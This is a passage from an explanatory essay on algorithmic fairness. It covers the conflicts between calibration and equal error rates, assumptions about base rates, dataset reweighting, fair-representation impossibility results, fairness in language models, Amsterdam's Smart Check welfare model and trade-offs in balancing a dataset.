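Calibration also ensures that "the same score means the same thing" only across the groups for which it is checked. *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises Hu's argument that an imperfect score calibrated for one pair of groups cannot be calibrated for every other grouping of the same people. In the original medical test, 400 of the 500 people flagged in group A have the condition, so a score of 0.8 is calibrated for them. If half of the 500 smoke, and 230 of the smokers and 170 of the non-smokers have the condition, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 92% risk among smokers and a 68% risk among non-smokers.

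### When calibration matters

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They count a practice as unfair if it is discriminatory, which typically means that it treats people worse because they belong to a social group and leaves them worse off than others.

They first imagine a service that recommends films. Ann and Bob gain one unit of benefit from watching a film they like, lose one from watching a film they dislike, and get nothing if they don't watch. A film with a probability *p* of pleasing them is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so they should watch it if *p* is above 0.5. If all values of *p* are equally common, this rule gives an average benefit of 0.25 per recommendation. The service's scores are calibrated for Ann and other women but not for Bob and other men, so it leaves men worse off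 because they are men. If Bob's scores are always 0.2 too high, for example, he watches every film with a true chance above 0.3 of pleasing him, and his average benefit falls to 0.21.

Equal error rates would not prevent this. The service could make the same number of bad recommendations to men and women, but those films could have a 10% chance of success for men and a 40% chance for women. A man would then lose 0.8 units on average from each bad recommendation, and a woman would lose 0.2.

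In the second case, a judge deciding whether to release prisoners starts with calibrated risk scores but uses different cut-offs for men and women to equalise the error rates. The resulting ratings of "high risk" and "low risk" are not calibrated between the sexes. Loi and Heitz assume that the only people harmed are those who stay in prison but would not have reoffended. Equal error rates give men and women who would not reoffend the same chance of this harm. Neither sex is worse off, so the lack of calibration is not discriminatory.

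That conclusion depends on whose harm the judge averages. If a flag from the original medical test led to isolation, 20% of healthy people in each group would be isolated needlessly, but they would make up 100 of the 1,000 people in group A and 160 of the 1,000 in group B. Loi and Heitz acknowledge the problem and note that equalising the harm per member of each group would require a different rule, though that rule wouldn't require calibration either.

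The judge's case is also a weaker challenge to Hedden than it may seem, because the underlying scores are still calibrated and Hedden allows decision-makers to use different cut-offs for different groups. The dispute is partly about whether fairness applies to the prediction or to the decision. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) recommends treating the two as separate problems because they have different aims.

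Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition of discrimination Loi and Heitz use, is a clearer opponent of Hedden. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair in ordinary hiring, and that there is no obvious reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. The argument depends on that judgement about hiring, but an applicant whose references employers routinely discount because of race might well call the practice unfair.

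A principle from Loi and two colleagues could help someone choose a criterion. It requires that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of their social group. If having a condition justifies treatment, sick people in both groups should have the same chance of treatment, which leads to a criterion based on error rates. If the justification is instead a person's risk given the available evidence, people with the same risk should have the same chance of treatment. A curator often doesn't know which decisions a dataset will support, so it makes sense to keep both the outcomes and the group labels, which let users apply either criterion.

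Other philosophers have tried to replace calibration with a weaker condition. Eva proposes "base rate tracking", under which differences between groups' average scores must match the differences between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) introduces a condition called Spanning, which is implied by calibration and compatible with equalized odds even in non-trivial cases. If fairness requires only Spanning rather than calibration, this part of the conflict disappears.

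### Error rates as a warning

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive values help people decide what to believe about someone, whereas questions of fairness usually concern what to do.

| Measure | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, among people who test positive | 60/80 = 75% | 16/21 = 76% |
| Healthy, among people who test negative | 14/20 = 70% | 57/79 = 72% |
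| Positive, among sick people | 60/66 = 91% | 16/38 = 42% |
| Negative, among healthy people | 14/34 = 41% | 57/62 = 92% |
| False alarms and missed cases | 20 and 6 | 5 and 22 |

A doctor can trust a test result about equally for either group, but more than half of healthy Greens test positive and more than half of sick Blues test negative.

Hellman focuses on the balance between false alarms and missed cases. Someone who sets up a test or risk score has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a missed case, and fairness requires weighing these errors the same way for both groups. A different balance between groups may be a sign of a problem, such as biased data or an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice.

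A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives does not prove unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In the original medical test, for example, the ratio differs even though both groups have the same error rates. Hellman therefore treats a difference in the ratio as grounds for suspicion, which is close to Hedden's view that violations can be evidence of unfairness. They disagree more about calibration. The film example counts against Hellman's division between belief and action, because Bob's false beliefs about films lead directly to worse choices.

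Hellman's preferred remedy is to make predictions more accurate. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black defendants, and an algorithm can account for this only if it has data on race. Hellman argues that American law restricts such uses of race less than many developers assume. A curator who agrees would record protected attributes and investigate unequal error rates before trying to equalize them.

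### What do the base rates record?

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute compared scores with recorded arrests, and neither separation nor sufficiency can reveal errors in those records. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that people's choice of fairness method depends partly on unstated beliefs about the data. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, the measurements of those qualities, and the decision itself. A university might care about applicants' perseverance, measure it with a questionnaire, and decide whom to admit.

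Nobody can observe the underlying qualities directly, so a designer has to make an assumption. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements preserve the real differences between people almost exactly. The alternative, "we're all equal", is that the groups are nearly identical in the qualities that matter, so group differences in the measurements are distortions.

Each assumption supports a different guarantee. Suppose measurement changes the distance between any two people by at most δ, and the decision rule changes it by at most δ′. Two people who are really a distance *d* apart then receive decisions at most *d* + δ + δ′ apart, so similar people get similar treatment, which is a form of individual fairness. This guarantee can't hold for yes/no decisions, because two nearly identical people on either side of a cut-off get opposite answers. If the groups are instead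 really within ε of each other, and a rule keeps their decisions within ε′, the whole process changes the distance between the groups by at most the larger of ε and ε′. For yes/no decisions, such a rule selects people from each group at nearly equal rates.

A method chosen under the wrong assumption can do harm. If two groups really differ in qualifications, equalising their selection rates means rejecting some people from one group who are better qualified than people selected from the other. If the measurements are distorted, decisions that rely on them will be distorted too.

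In the invented population, the records show the condition in 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A curator who trusts the records will conclude that group B has 200 cases. A curator who believes that the groups are equally sick might conclude that both have a rate of 50%, and that doctors have missed 300 cases in group B. If the original test, developed with the faulty records, flags these 300 people at the same rate as everyone else recorded as healthy, it will flag 60 of them.

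| Group B, original test | If the records are right | If 300 cases are missing |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 500 |
| Flagged, among people with the condition | 160/200 = 80% | 220/500 = 44% |
| Flagged, among people without it | 160/800 = 20% | 100/500 = 20% |
| With the condition, among people flagged | 160/320 = 50% | 220/320 = 69% |

The test seemed to satisfy separation, but if the cases are missing, it detects 80% of the sick people in group A and only 44% in group B. With equal base rates, the theorems would no longer rule out meeting all the criteria at once, but the curator could not use the existing labels to check whether the criteria were met.

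Someone who believes that the groups are equal still doesn't know their common rate. It could be 20%, with 300 false diagnoses in group A, or something in between. The groups may also differ in reality, but by less than the records suggest. Friedler and colleagues allow for this, since a distortion can add to a real difference.

A hospital can often check whether its records are right by giving a more reliable test to a random sample of 100 people in group B whom the records list as healthy. If the records are right, it should find almost no cases, but if 300 of the 800 people listed as healthy are sick, it should find about 38. The result would be a better basis for correcting labels than a general belief about equality.

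Crime is harder to check because, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out, researchers usually can't measure the true rate of reoffending. Hellman recalls the 1976 Supreme Court case *Craig v. Boren*, about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited young men's higher arrest rate for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men but have reckless young women "chivalrously escorted home".

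Friedler and colleagues also describe a moral version of "we're all equal". A university may accept that applicants from poor schools are less prepared but decide not to hold their schooling against them. This can justify equal admission rates, but an unjust cause doesn't always call for equal rates. If more people in group A have the condition because of a polluting factory, a hospital that flagged both groups at equal rates would deny group A some of the treatment it needs. The curator must therefore consider how a decision affects people as well as whether the data are accurate.

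### From formal to substantive fairness

Some critics dispute the premise of the debate over criteria. Green and Hu, quoted in *Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote in 2018 that treating an incompatibility of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Green later contrasted formal algorithmic fairness, which judges a decision procedure in isolation, with substantive algorithmic fairness, which also considers the social inequalities around it. Reformers who take the substantive approach ask why the groups differ, how a decision affects people, and whether an algorithm or some other change would reduce the injustice.

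This approach can make a conflict matter less without resolving it mathematically. If a flag from the improved medical test means ten days in isolation, healthy people in group A spend an average of 1.5 more days isolated than healthy people in group B. Reducing isolation to two days would cut the difference to 0.3 days without changing the test or its error rates. A government could also address whatever makes the condition more common in group A.

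Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion while still holding that the predictor can be fair. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but burdens poor drivers more. Cutting taxes for low earners may be better than complicating the charge with exemptions. Similarly, it may be better to keep an accurate predictor and change the decisions or social conditions around it. Where that is not feasible, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it.

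Zhang (2022) argues that if what matters is that people relate to one another as equals, courts that use pretrial risk scores should lower the scores of black defendants, although abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still. Lowering calibrated scores for one group would deliberately give up calibration, which is hard to reconcile with Hedden's account of what fairness requires of a predictor.

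A curator who adopts the substantive approach would start from the decision the data will inform, and might refuse to build the dataset. The curator might also record possible causes, such as exposure to pollution, so that the data could support prevention as well as prediction. Verifying success by this standard is harder than comparing two error rates, and curators rarely control the length of an isolation period or the tax system.

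### Keeping contradictory criteria

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) recommends keeping criteria that conflict and treating each as a separate aim. The paper gives three reasons. First, different criteria express different values, so dropping one may exclude the people who hold the value it expresses. Second, the word "fair", like "game", covers many things that have no single feature in common, so one measure would capture only part of its meaning. Third, the paper argues that training a model on conflicting aims can stop it from exploiting the weaknesses of any single measure.

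The last reason has the weakest support in the case of fairness. One of Dai and Xiao's examples is a model that learned to label parts of an image and estimate depth at the same time. A method for handling conflicts between the two tasks improved the labelling by 2.3 percentage points and made the depth estimates more accurate. But a perfect model could do both tasks, whereas even a perfect predictor can't satisfy both independence and sufficiency when base rates differ.

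The argument from values also supports some criteria more than others. Some measures are algebraic variants of others and express no separate value, and Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem shows that no finite list can cover every difference between groups. A criterion can be useful for finding problems but still be a poor aim. A developer who gave enough weight to equal false positive rates would reject the improved medical test, even though the improvement harmed nobody.

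Dai and Xiao propose that researchers define how much inconsistency is acceptable, record the values behind each measure, and display several measures together. For a curator, this would mean releasing group labels and outcomes in enough detail for others to calculate the measures they care about. Anyone who trains a single model on the data must still decide how much weight to give each aim.

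## Can a dataset be built so that every definition holds?

The impossibility theorems apply only when base rates differ, and a curator can equalise the base rates in a dataset without collecting any new records. The usual method is joint balancing, which gives each record a weight:

weight = P(label) × P(group) ÷ P(label, group)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this label and group if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually have both. In the invented population, 35% of the 2,000 people have the condition, and each group makes up half. If group and condition were unrelated, 0.35 × 0.5 = 17.5% of the records would describe members of group A with the condition. The actual share is 25%, so each of these records gets a weight of 0.175/0.25 = 0.7.

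| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the condition | 500 | 0.7 | 350 |
| Group A, without it | 500 | 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, with the condition | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, without it | 800 | 0.8125 | 650 |

Both groups now have a base rate of 35%. On the weighted records, the original medical test makes 280 correct flags, 130 false alarms, 70 missed cases and 520 correct all-clears in each group. Because all four counts match, the test meets every criterion that compares yes/no predictions and outcomes between the two groups. In both groups, its predictive value is 68% (280/410) and its selection rate is 41%.

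Balancing a dataset makes it possible for a test to meet all the criteria at once, but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a test could select the same proportion of each group but detect a larger share of the cases in one group than in the other.

The weights change the records but not the population. When a hospital uses the test, 80% of flagged patients in group A have the condition, compared with 50% in group B. A model trained on the balanced records would give all flagged patients a score of 0.68, too low for group A and too high for group B.

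A hospital that knows the real base rates can correct the scores. In the balanced data, the odds that a flagged person is sick are 280 to 130, or 2.15 to 1. Group A's odds of having the condition are 1 to 1 in reality but 0.54 to 1 in the balanced data. The hospital therefore multiplies 2.15 by 1/0.54 and gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The same calculation for group B gives even odds, or 50%. The scores are calibrated again, but people with the same test result now get different scores in the two groups and independence fails, so the criteria still conflict when the hospital uses the data.

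The exception is a population in which the original labels were wrong and the groups really have the condition equally often. Even then, balancing doesn't correct any labels. If doctors missed 300 cases in group B, those 300 people are still labeled healthy, and the true rate is 50% in each group instead of 35%.

Ways to balance a dataset include reweighting and resampling, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026). Resampling means copying records from the smaller combinations of group and label or deleting records from the larger ones. Deletion can discard much of the data. To give both groups a base rate of 35%, a curator would keep 200 sick and 371 healthy people in each and delete 858 of the 2,000 records.

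### Balanced data, unfair model

A model may learn something unwanted even from balanced data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that the effect of balancing depends on what causes what in the data. They wanted models to remain equally accurate when the label becomes more or less correlated with another factor, such as a person's group or the background of a photograph.

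In some tasks, the label causes the features. For example, someone who means to write a 7 makes the strokes of a 7. In others, the features cause the label, as when a review's text persuades readers to mark it as helpful. The team altered real datasets to create four cases.

1. **The label causes the features, and the other factor is separate.** The models had to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The team added a strip of red or blue noise to each image, with the colour closely correlated with the answer.
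2. **The features cause the label.** The models judged whether Amazon reviews were helpful. The team changed common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others.
3. **A second factor also correlates with the label.** The digit images had a green cross on the left or right as well as the coloured noise, and the team balanced only the noise.
4. **A feature mixes the label and the factor.** The colour of the noise depended on both, so balancing could not separate them.

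The table gives the results. The last three columns come from test data in which the factor had no correlation with the label.

| Case and training data | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy without the correlation | Accuracy in the worst subgroup | Gap in equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unbalanced | 94% | 72% | 38% | 0.54 |
| 1, jointly balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% | 0.02 |
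| 2, balanced by label only | 66% | 56% | 9% | 0.54 |
| 2, jointly balanced | 57% | 58% | 40% | 0.06 |
| 3, jointly balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% | 0.09 |
| 4, jointly balanced | 90% | 67% | 0% | 0.55 |

Balancing worked in the first case because, among images of the same digit, colour was unrelated to shape. Once colour was also unrelated to the label, the model gained nothing by using it. Schrouff and colleagues tried to predict the colour from the model's internal representation of each image and did no better than chance, whereas with the unbalanced data they had succeeded almost every time.

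In the fourth case, one colour appeared in the training data with only one of the two answers. A model that learned this pattern would misclassify every test image that paired the colour with the other answer, which would explain the 0% accuracy in one subgroup. In the third case, balancing the noise did not remove the correlation with the green cross, so the model could use the cross instead.

The failure with the reviews is less obvious. Balancing brought the error rates much closer together, but the model was right only 57% of the time. Schrouff and colleagues compare this with 66% for a model trained on data balanced by label alone. That comparison overstates the loss of accuracy, because each model was tested on data like its own training data, and the second could exploit the altered words. When it couldn't, it scored 56%, slightly below the jointly balanced model.

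Balancing harmed the reviews data in another way, as an invented example shows. Suppose a site has 200 book reviews and 200 toy reviews, and half of each are detailed. Readers mark all 100 detailed book reviews and 50 of the other book reviews as helpful, but only 50 toy reviews, all detailed. Balancing gives the 50 unhelpful book reviews and the 50 helpful toy reviews a weight of 2, and everything else a weight of two thirds. Detailed reviews then make up 33% of the book reviews and 67% of the toy reviews, although they were equally common before.

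This matters if a developer also trains the model to ignore differences between the groups. In the original data, such a model can still use the amount of detail in a review, because the level of detail does not differ between books and toys. In the balanced data it does differ, so the model learns to discard it. Schrouff and colleagues found this pattern in the Amazon reviews. A training penalty for differences between the groups worked well on the unbalanced data. Models that combined the penalty with balancing were less accurate, and at medium penalties their accuracy varied more with the strength of the correlation.

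A similar penalty, applied separately to each label, changed little in the first case and greatly improved results for the worst subgroup in the fourth. It made things worse in the third, apparently because the model relied on the green cross instead. A curator therefore needs some idea of the underlying causes before choosing a remedy, and can't assume that combining two remedies will work better than using one.

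The team also tested a real correlation in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about half of the people not labelled male have blond hair, compared with 7% of the men. On balanced test data, a model trained on the original photographs detected blond hair with 79% accuracy overall and 31% in its worst subgroup. Joint balancing raised these figures to 84% and 67%, and lowered the gap in equalized odds from 0.24 to 0.13. A model trained with the penalty instead of balancing almost eliminated the gap, at 0.001, but was only 15% accurate in its worst subgroup, so a model can have nearly equal error rates and still predict very poorly.

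Schrouff and colleagues introduced the correlation in the digit experiments themselves, so data without it were the right standard. A difference in base rates between groups of patients, however, may be real. The digit experiments therefore show that balancing can stop a model from relying on an irrelevant feature, but not that it can satisfy every fairness criterion in a population where base rates differ.

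### Data for tasks that nobody has chosen

Balancing a dataset requires a label, but the creators of a public dataset often don't know which outcomes later users will predict. Some researchers have therefore tried to transform the features instead, into what is called a fair representation. Early proponents hoped that it would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", whatever the task.

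*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can do this. Its result for demographic parity starts from any rule that accepts some kinds of people and rejects others.

1. If the rule accepts some members of group A and rejects others, pick any member of group B. Some member of group A gets the opposite decision.
2. If the rule treats all of group A alike, it must give someone in group B the opposite decision, since it doesn't treat everyone alike.
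3. Either way, there is one kind of person from each group, and the rule accepts one kind and rejects the other.
4. A bank branch whose applicants were all of these two kinds would accept everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

Only a rule that makes the same decision about everyone guarantees equal selection rates for every possible set of applicants. Extreme cases are rare in practice, but applicants do differ between universities, courses and years, so equalising selection rates for last year's applicants does not guarantee equal rates for this year's.

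Equalized odds also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Suppose that 30% of the people in each group need glasses, whether or not they have the medical condition, and that a representation lets a model detect the condition perfectly. The model then has equal error rates for the condition, but if someone uses it to decide who needs glasses, it will flag 50% of the people in group A who don't need them and 20% of those in group B. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can allow accurate predictions for two different tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for both, unless the groups have equal base rates in both tasks.

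The fairness guarantee is hard to give because it has to cover malicious users, who might train any model the data allow. Lechner and colleagues distinguish them from users who care only about accuracy and users who want to be fair. A user who wants to be fair and has labelled data for the task can still train a model and check whether it is fair. In most earlier papers that reported fair representations, the researchers had such data or at least knew the population on which they would measure fairness.

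The type of user also affects which features a curator should include. For example, a malicious user can use group membership to discriminate, while a fair one can use it to set separate cut-offs. Lechner and colleagues prove that a feature's effect on fairness can depend on the user even when the feature does not correlate with group membership. They also show that the same feature can make a representation fairer when combined with one set of features and less fair with another. A curator therefore can't classify features as fair or unfair by examining each separately.

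Knowing the task doesn't remove the difficulty. If a dataset's features contain no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, any model built on them would satisfy independence and separation. But Matsui Smola and Smola prove that such features can't help predict the outcome when base rates differ between groups.

The proof is the same as for independence and separation, with features in place of predictions. Suppose a disease is more common in one group than in another, but a symptom is equally common among sick people in both groups and equally common among healthy people in both. The symptom can be equally common in the two groups overall only if it is as common among healthy people as among sick people, which makes it useless for diagnosis. The same holds for any combination of symptoms.

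On the jointly balanced data, a useful symptom can pass both checks. If it appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, its weighted share is 41% in both groups. In the real population, the symptom appears in 50% of group A and 32% of group B. A curator who tested the features only on balanced data would conclude that the symptom contained no information about group membership, even though it does among the hospital's patients.

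Features can keep some predictive value if the curator accepts some difference between the groups, within the same limit that applies to decisions. Matsui Smola and Smola do not determine which features are best when the data must serve a family of tasks.

### General-purpose language models

The problem of unknown tasks is especially severe for large language models, because people use the same model to screen résumés, write emails and answer medical questions. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that existing fairness criteria can't work for such a system as a whole.

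Group fairness criteria are defined over a population, but the training text isn't a table of people with recorded groups and outcomes, so a curator has no base rates to balance. Even if a developer chose a population, the model would soon be used with other populations.

Different uses also need different information. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone writing about a dispute at work may need to explain that gender played a part in it. Removing every attribute that could be sensitive in some setting would leave the model with little information. Deleting attributes from text can also destroy its meaning. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice has an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer guess that she speaks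 Portuguese, the language of Brazil.

Researchers have found a version of this problem in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Some tried to remove gender from them by deleting the direction that separates "he" from "she". A later study found that words associated with the same gender still tended to be close together, so the deletion had mostly hidden the association rather than removed it.

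Developers often connect several models, and the combined system can be unfair even if each model is fair on its own. Suppose two screening models each select half of the men and half of the women, and an employer interviews only people whom both select. If the models select the same men but have no women in common, half of the men get an interview and none of the women do.

Anthis and colleagues conclude that general fairness is impossible for a language model, but they did not develop their arguments mathematically, and they accept that new frameworks might avoid the difficulties. They also write that conflicting group criteria cannot hold in real settings "even to an approximation". This claim is too strong, because most group criteria can be met together to within a few points when base rates are close.

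The argument is weaker when an organisation uses a language model for a single purpose. A bank that uses one to assess loans knows who its applicants are and can later find out who repaid, so it can compare error rates as it would for any other classifier. Anthis and colleagues recommend this sort of testing in context, and suggest that models might eventually follow a general instruction to apply whatever standard of fairness suits the situation. If so, much of the work of making a model fair would move from the training data to the instructions, though someone would still have to choose the standard.

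### Amsterdam's welfare applications

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check for a single task and a population it knew. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that might contain errors and needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag is a burden on the applicant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the model on its own records, using tests designed by journalists.

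The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 features, such as applicants' assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among everyone | 53% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone | 18% | 14% |
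| Flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 44% | 26% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33% | 40% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, while the last shows that a flag was less reliable for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that investigators had found problems with about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones, so the groups had different recorded base rates.

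The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags, reasoning that innocent people should bear the burden of investigation equally, whatever their background. This differs from equalising false positive rates. To wrongly flag 10% of everyone in each group, the original medical test would need a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 12.5% in group B.

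The city tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then reweighted the training data to correct for nationality only. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among applications that had not. These changes go in the same direction as joint balancing, which lowers the weight of positive records in the group with the higher base rate.

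In new tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive rate. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The theorems rule out perfect equality on two measures at once, but not progress on both, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing the first of these trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. A sufficiently accurate model would have small gaps in both measures.

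In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city's caseworkers had shown the same pattern before the model existed. In November, the alderman for social affairs stopped the project, and the city went back to using caseworkers.

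Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that mistaken flags decreased. It calls the analysis of bias inconclusive. Before the pilot ended, the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

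The difference between men and women may be inconclusive. If the model wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of two percentage points in groups of that size. The true shares may have been higher, which would make the difference harder to dismiss.

The pilot also can't show whether reweighting caused the reversal by nationality. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally sent only about 7% of applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was therefore too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why they fell more heavily on Dutch applicants. Weights calculated from past investigations equalise the base rates among the people who were investigated. If the differences between groups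 are not the same among new applicants, those weights can correct too little or too much.

### Equal callback rates in hiring

Amsterdam's labels were the judgements of its own investigators, which the city admitted were partly subjective. Researchers had a better way to estimate how far such labels were wrong when they used an earlier hiring experiment, in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The applicants had comparable skills and experience but differed in age, so the callback rates should have been equal if employers had ignored age. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

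In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict these callbacks, as an employer might to automate hiring. To balance the training data, they randomly deleted older applicants who had not received a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. Every model then selected the top 16% of applicants in the test data.

The team compared false positive rates, meaning the share selected among applicants who should not have had a callback. They first used the employers' decisions as the true labels. They then repaired the labels by estimating how much being young had improved each applicant's chances and swapping decisions until the callback rates were equal. Some younger applicants lost a callback and the same number of older ones gained one.

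| Training data | Test labels | Younger applicants' false positive rate minus older applicants' |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Balanced by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Balanced by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

These figures are for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. With the employers' labels, balancing seemed to have made the model favour older applicants instead of younger ones, but with the repaired labels it still favoured younger ones. For a neural network trained on the balanced data, the gap with repaired labels was 9.5 points.

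The original labels are misleading because some good decisions count as mistakes under them. Suppose an employer rejected a qualified older applicant because of age. If the model selects that applicant, the choice counts as a false positive, which raises the measured false positive rate for older people. Deleting records doesn't change the labels on the rest, so the model still learns that employers reject qualified older applicants.

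Sariola and colleagues then doubled the discrimination in the data by removing more of the older applicants who had received callbacks. The random forest trained on balanced data now had a gap of −3.8 points with the original labels and +13.3 with the repaired ones. They also resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers favoured. The neural network's gap was then −11 points with one set of labels and +27 with the other.

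The repaired labels are estimates. The experiment shows that the two callback rates should be equal, but it can't identify which applicants lost a callback because of their age. As printed, the repair procedure gives callbacks to the rejected older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least, although its stated purpose is to correct the decisions that age influenced most. If the team ran it that way, the repaired labels may be wrong for many older applicants. Models trained on repaired labels also have an advantage when the test labels were repaired in the same way.

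None of the models predicted callbacks well. The random forest trained on the original data ranked an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't in only about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The size of each gap is therefore uncertain, but the change of sign is a serious reason for caution when judging balanced training data by the labels that made balancing seem necessary.

The repair also depends on knowing that the two age groups were equally qualified. An employer with only its own hiring records would not know this. Its older and younger applicants may differ in experience, in which case equal callback rates could be as wrong as the original ones.

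## When does more diversity in one respect mean less in another?

Curators of photographs often have no outcome to predict, so they have no base rates to reconcile. They can still find, as P18 did, that correcting the balance of one attribute upsets the balance of another. Suppose a curator has 1,000 street photographs. Region X supplied 900, half taken by day and half at night. Region Y supplied 100, with 90 taken by day and 10 at night. Overall, 54% of the photographs were taken by day.

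The curator wants equal numbers from each region, so they keep all 100 photographs from Y and pick 100 from X at random. About 50 of those from X will have been taken by day and 50 at night. The new dataset has about 140 day photographs and 60 night photographs, so the split between day and night has gone from 54/46 to about 70/30.

Choosing X's photographs deliberately can restore the original split between day and night. A set of 200 needs 108 day photographs, and 90 come from Y, so X can supply only 18, along with 82 taken at night. Region and time of day now both have their intended shares, but 90% of the photographs from Y show daytime, compared with 18% of those from X. Anyone who used this dataset to compare a model's accuracy in the two regions would largely be comparing its accuracy on day and night photographs.

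To remove the link, the curator could take the same number of photographs from every combination of region and time. The pool has only 10 night photographs from Y, so this leaves 10 of each combination, or 40 in all.

| Selection | X, day / night | Y, day / night | Total | From Y | By day | Association bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 450 / 450 | 90 / 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 54% | 0.40 |
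| Equal regions, X chosen at random | 50 / 50 | 90 / 10 | 200 | 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Equal regions, X chosen to restore the day share | 18 / 82 | 90 / 10 | 200 | 50% | 54% | 0.72 |
| All combinations equal | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Day and night equal in each region | 450 / 450 | 10 / 10 | 920 | 2% | 50% | 0 |

The curator has to give up size, balance or the lack of correlation. The set of 40 is small, and the set of 920 is unbalanced between regions. A curator could also compromise by accepting 70% day photographs in both regions. Keeping 23 day and 10 night photographs from each would give 66 in all, with equal regions and almost no correlation between region and time of day.

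### When nothing has to give way

The largest dataset that has exactly the intended share of every combination is

size = min over combinations *c* of (number available in *c* ÷ intended share of *c*)

If each combination is to make up a quarter of the dataset, the pool's 10 night photographs from Y limit it to 10/0.25 = 40 images. Day photographs from Y would allow 360, and either kind from X would allow 1,800, so the curator's difficulty comes entirely from the shortage of night photographs from Y. If the pool had 50 of them, the curator could build a dataset of 200 images, split equally between regions and between day and night, with no link between region and time of day.

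Each new night photograph from Y lets the curator keep four more images, until the balanced dataset reaches 360 images and the day photographs from Y run out. Forty such photographs would therefore increase the dataset from 40 images to 200. A curator sampling at random from the same source would need about 4,000 photographs to find those 40, because only 1% of the pool shows Y at night. Enough of the right data would remove this conflict, unlike the one between calibration and equal error rates.

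The right data may be hard to get. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) warn in *Representation Matters* that collecting more data from particular groups can burden them with surveillance or bypass their consent. Some combinations of attributes don't exist, such as a photograph of a dark night in northern Norway in June.

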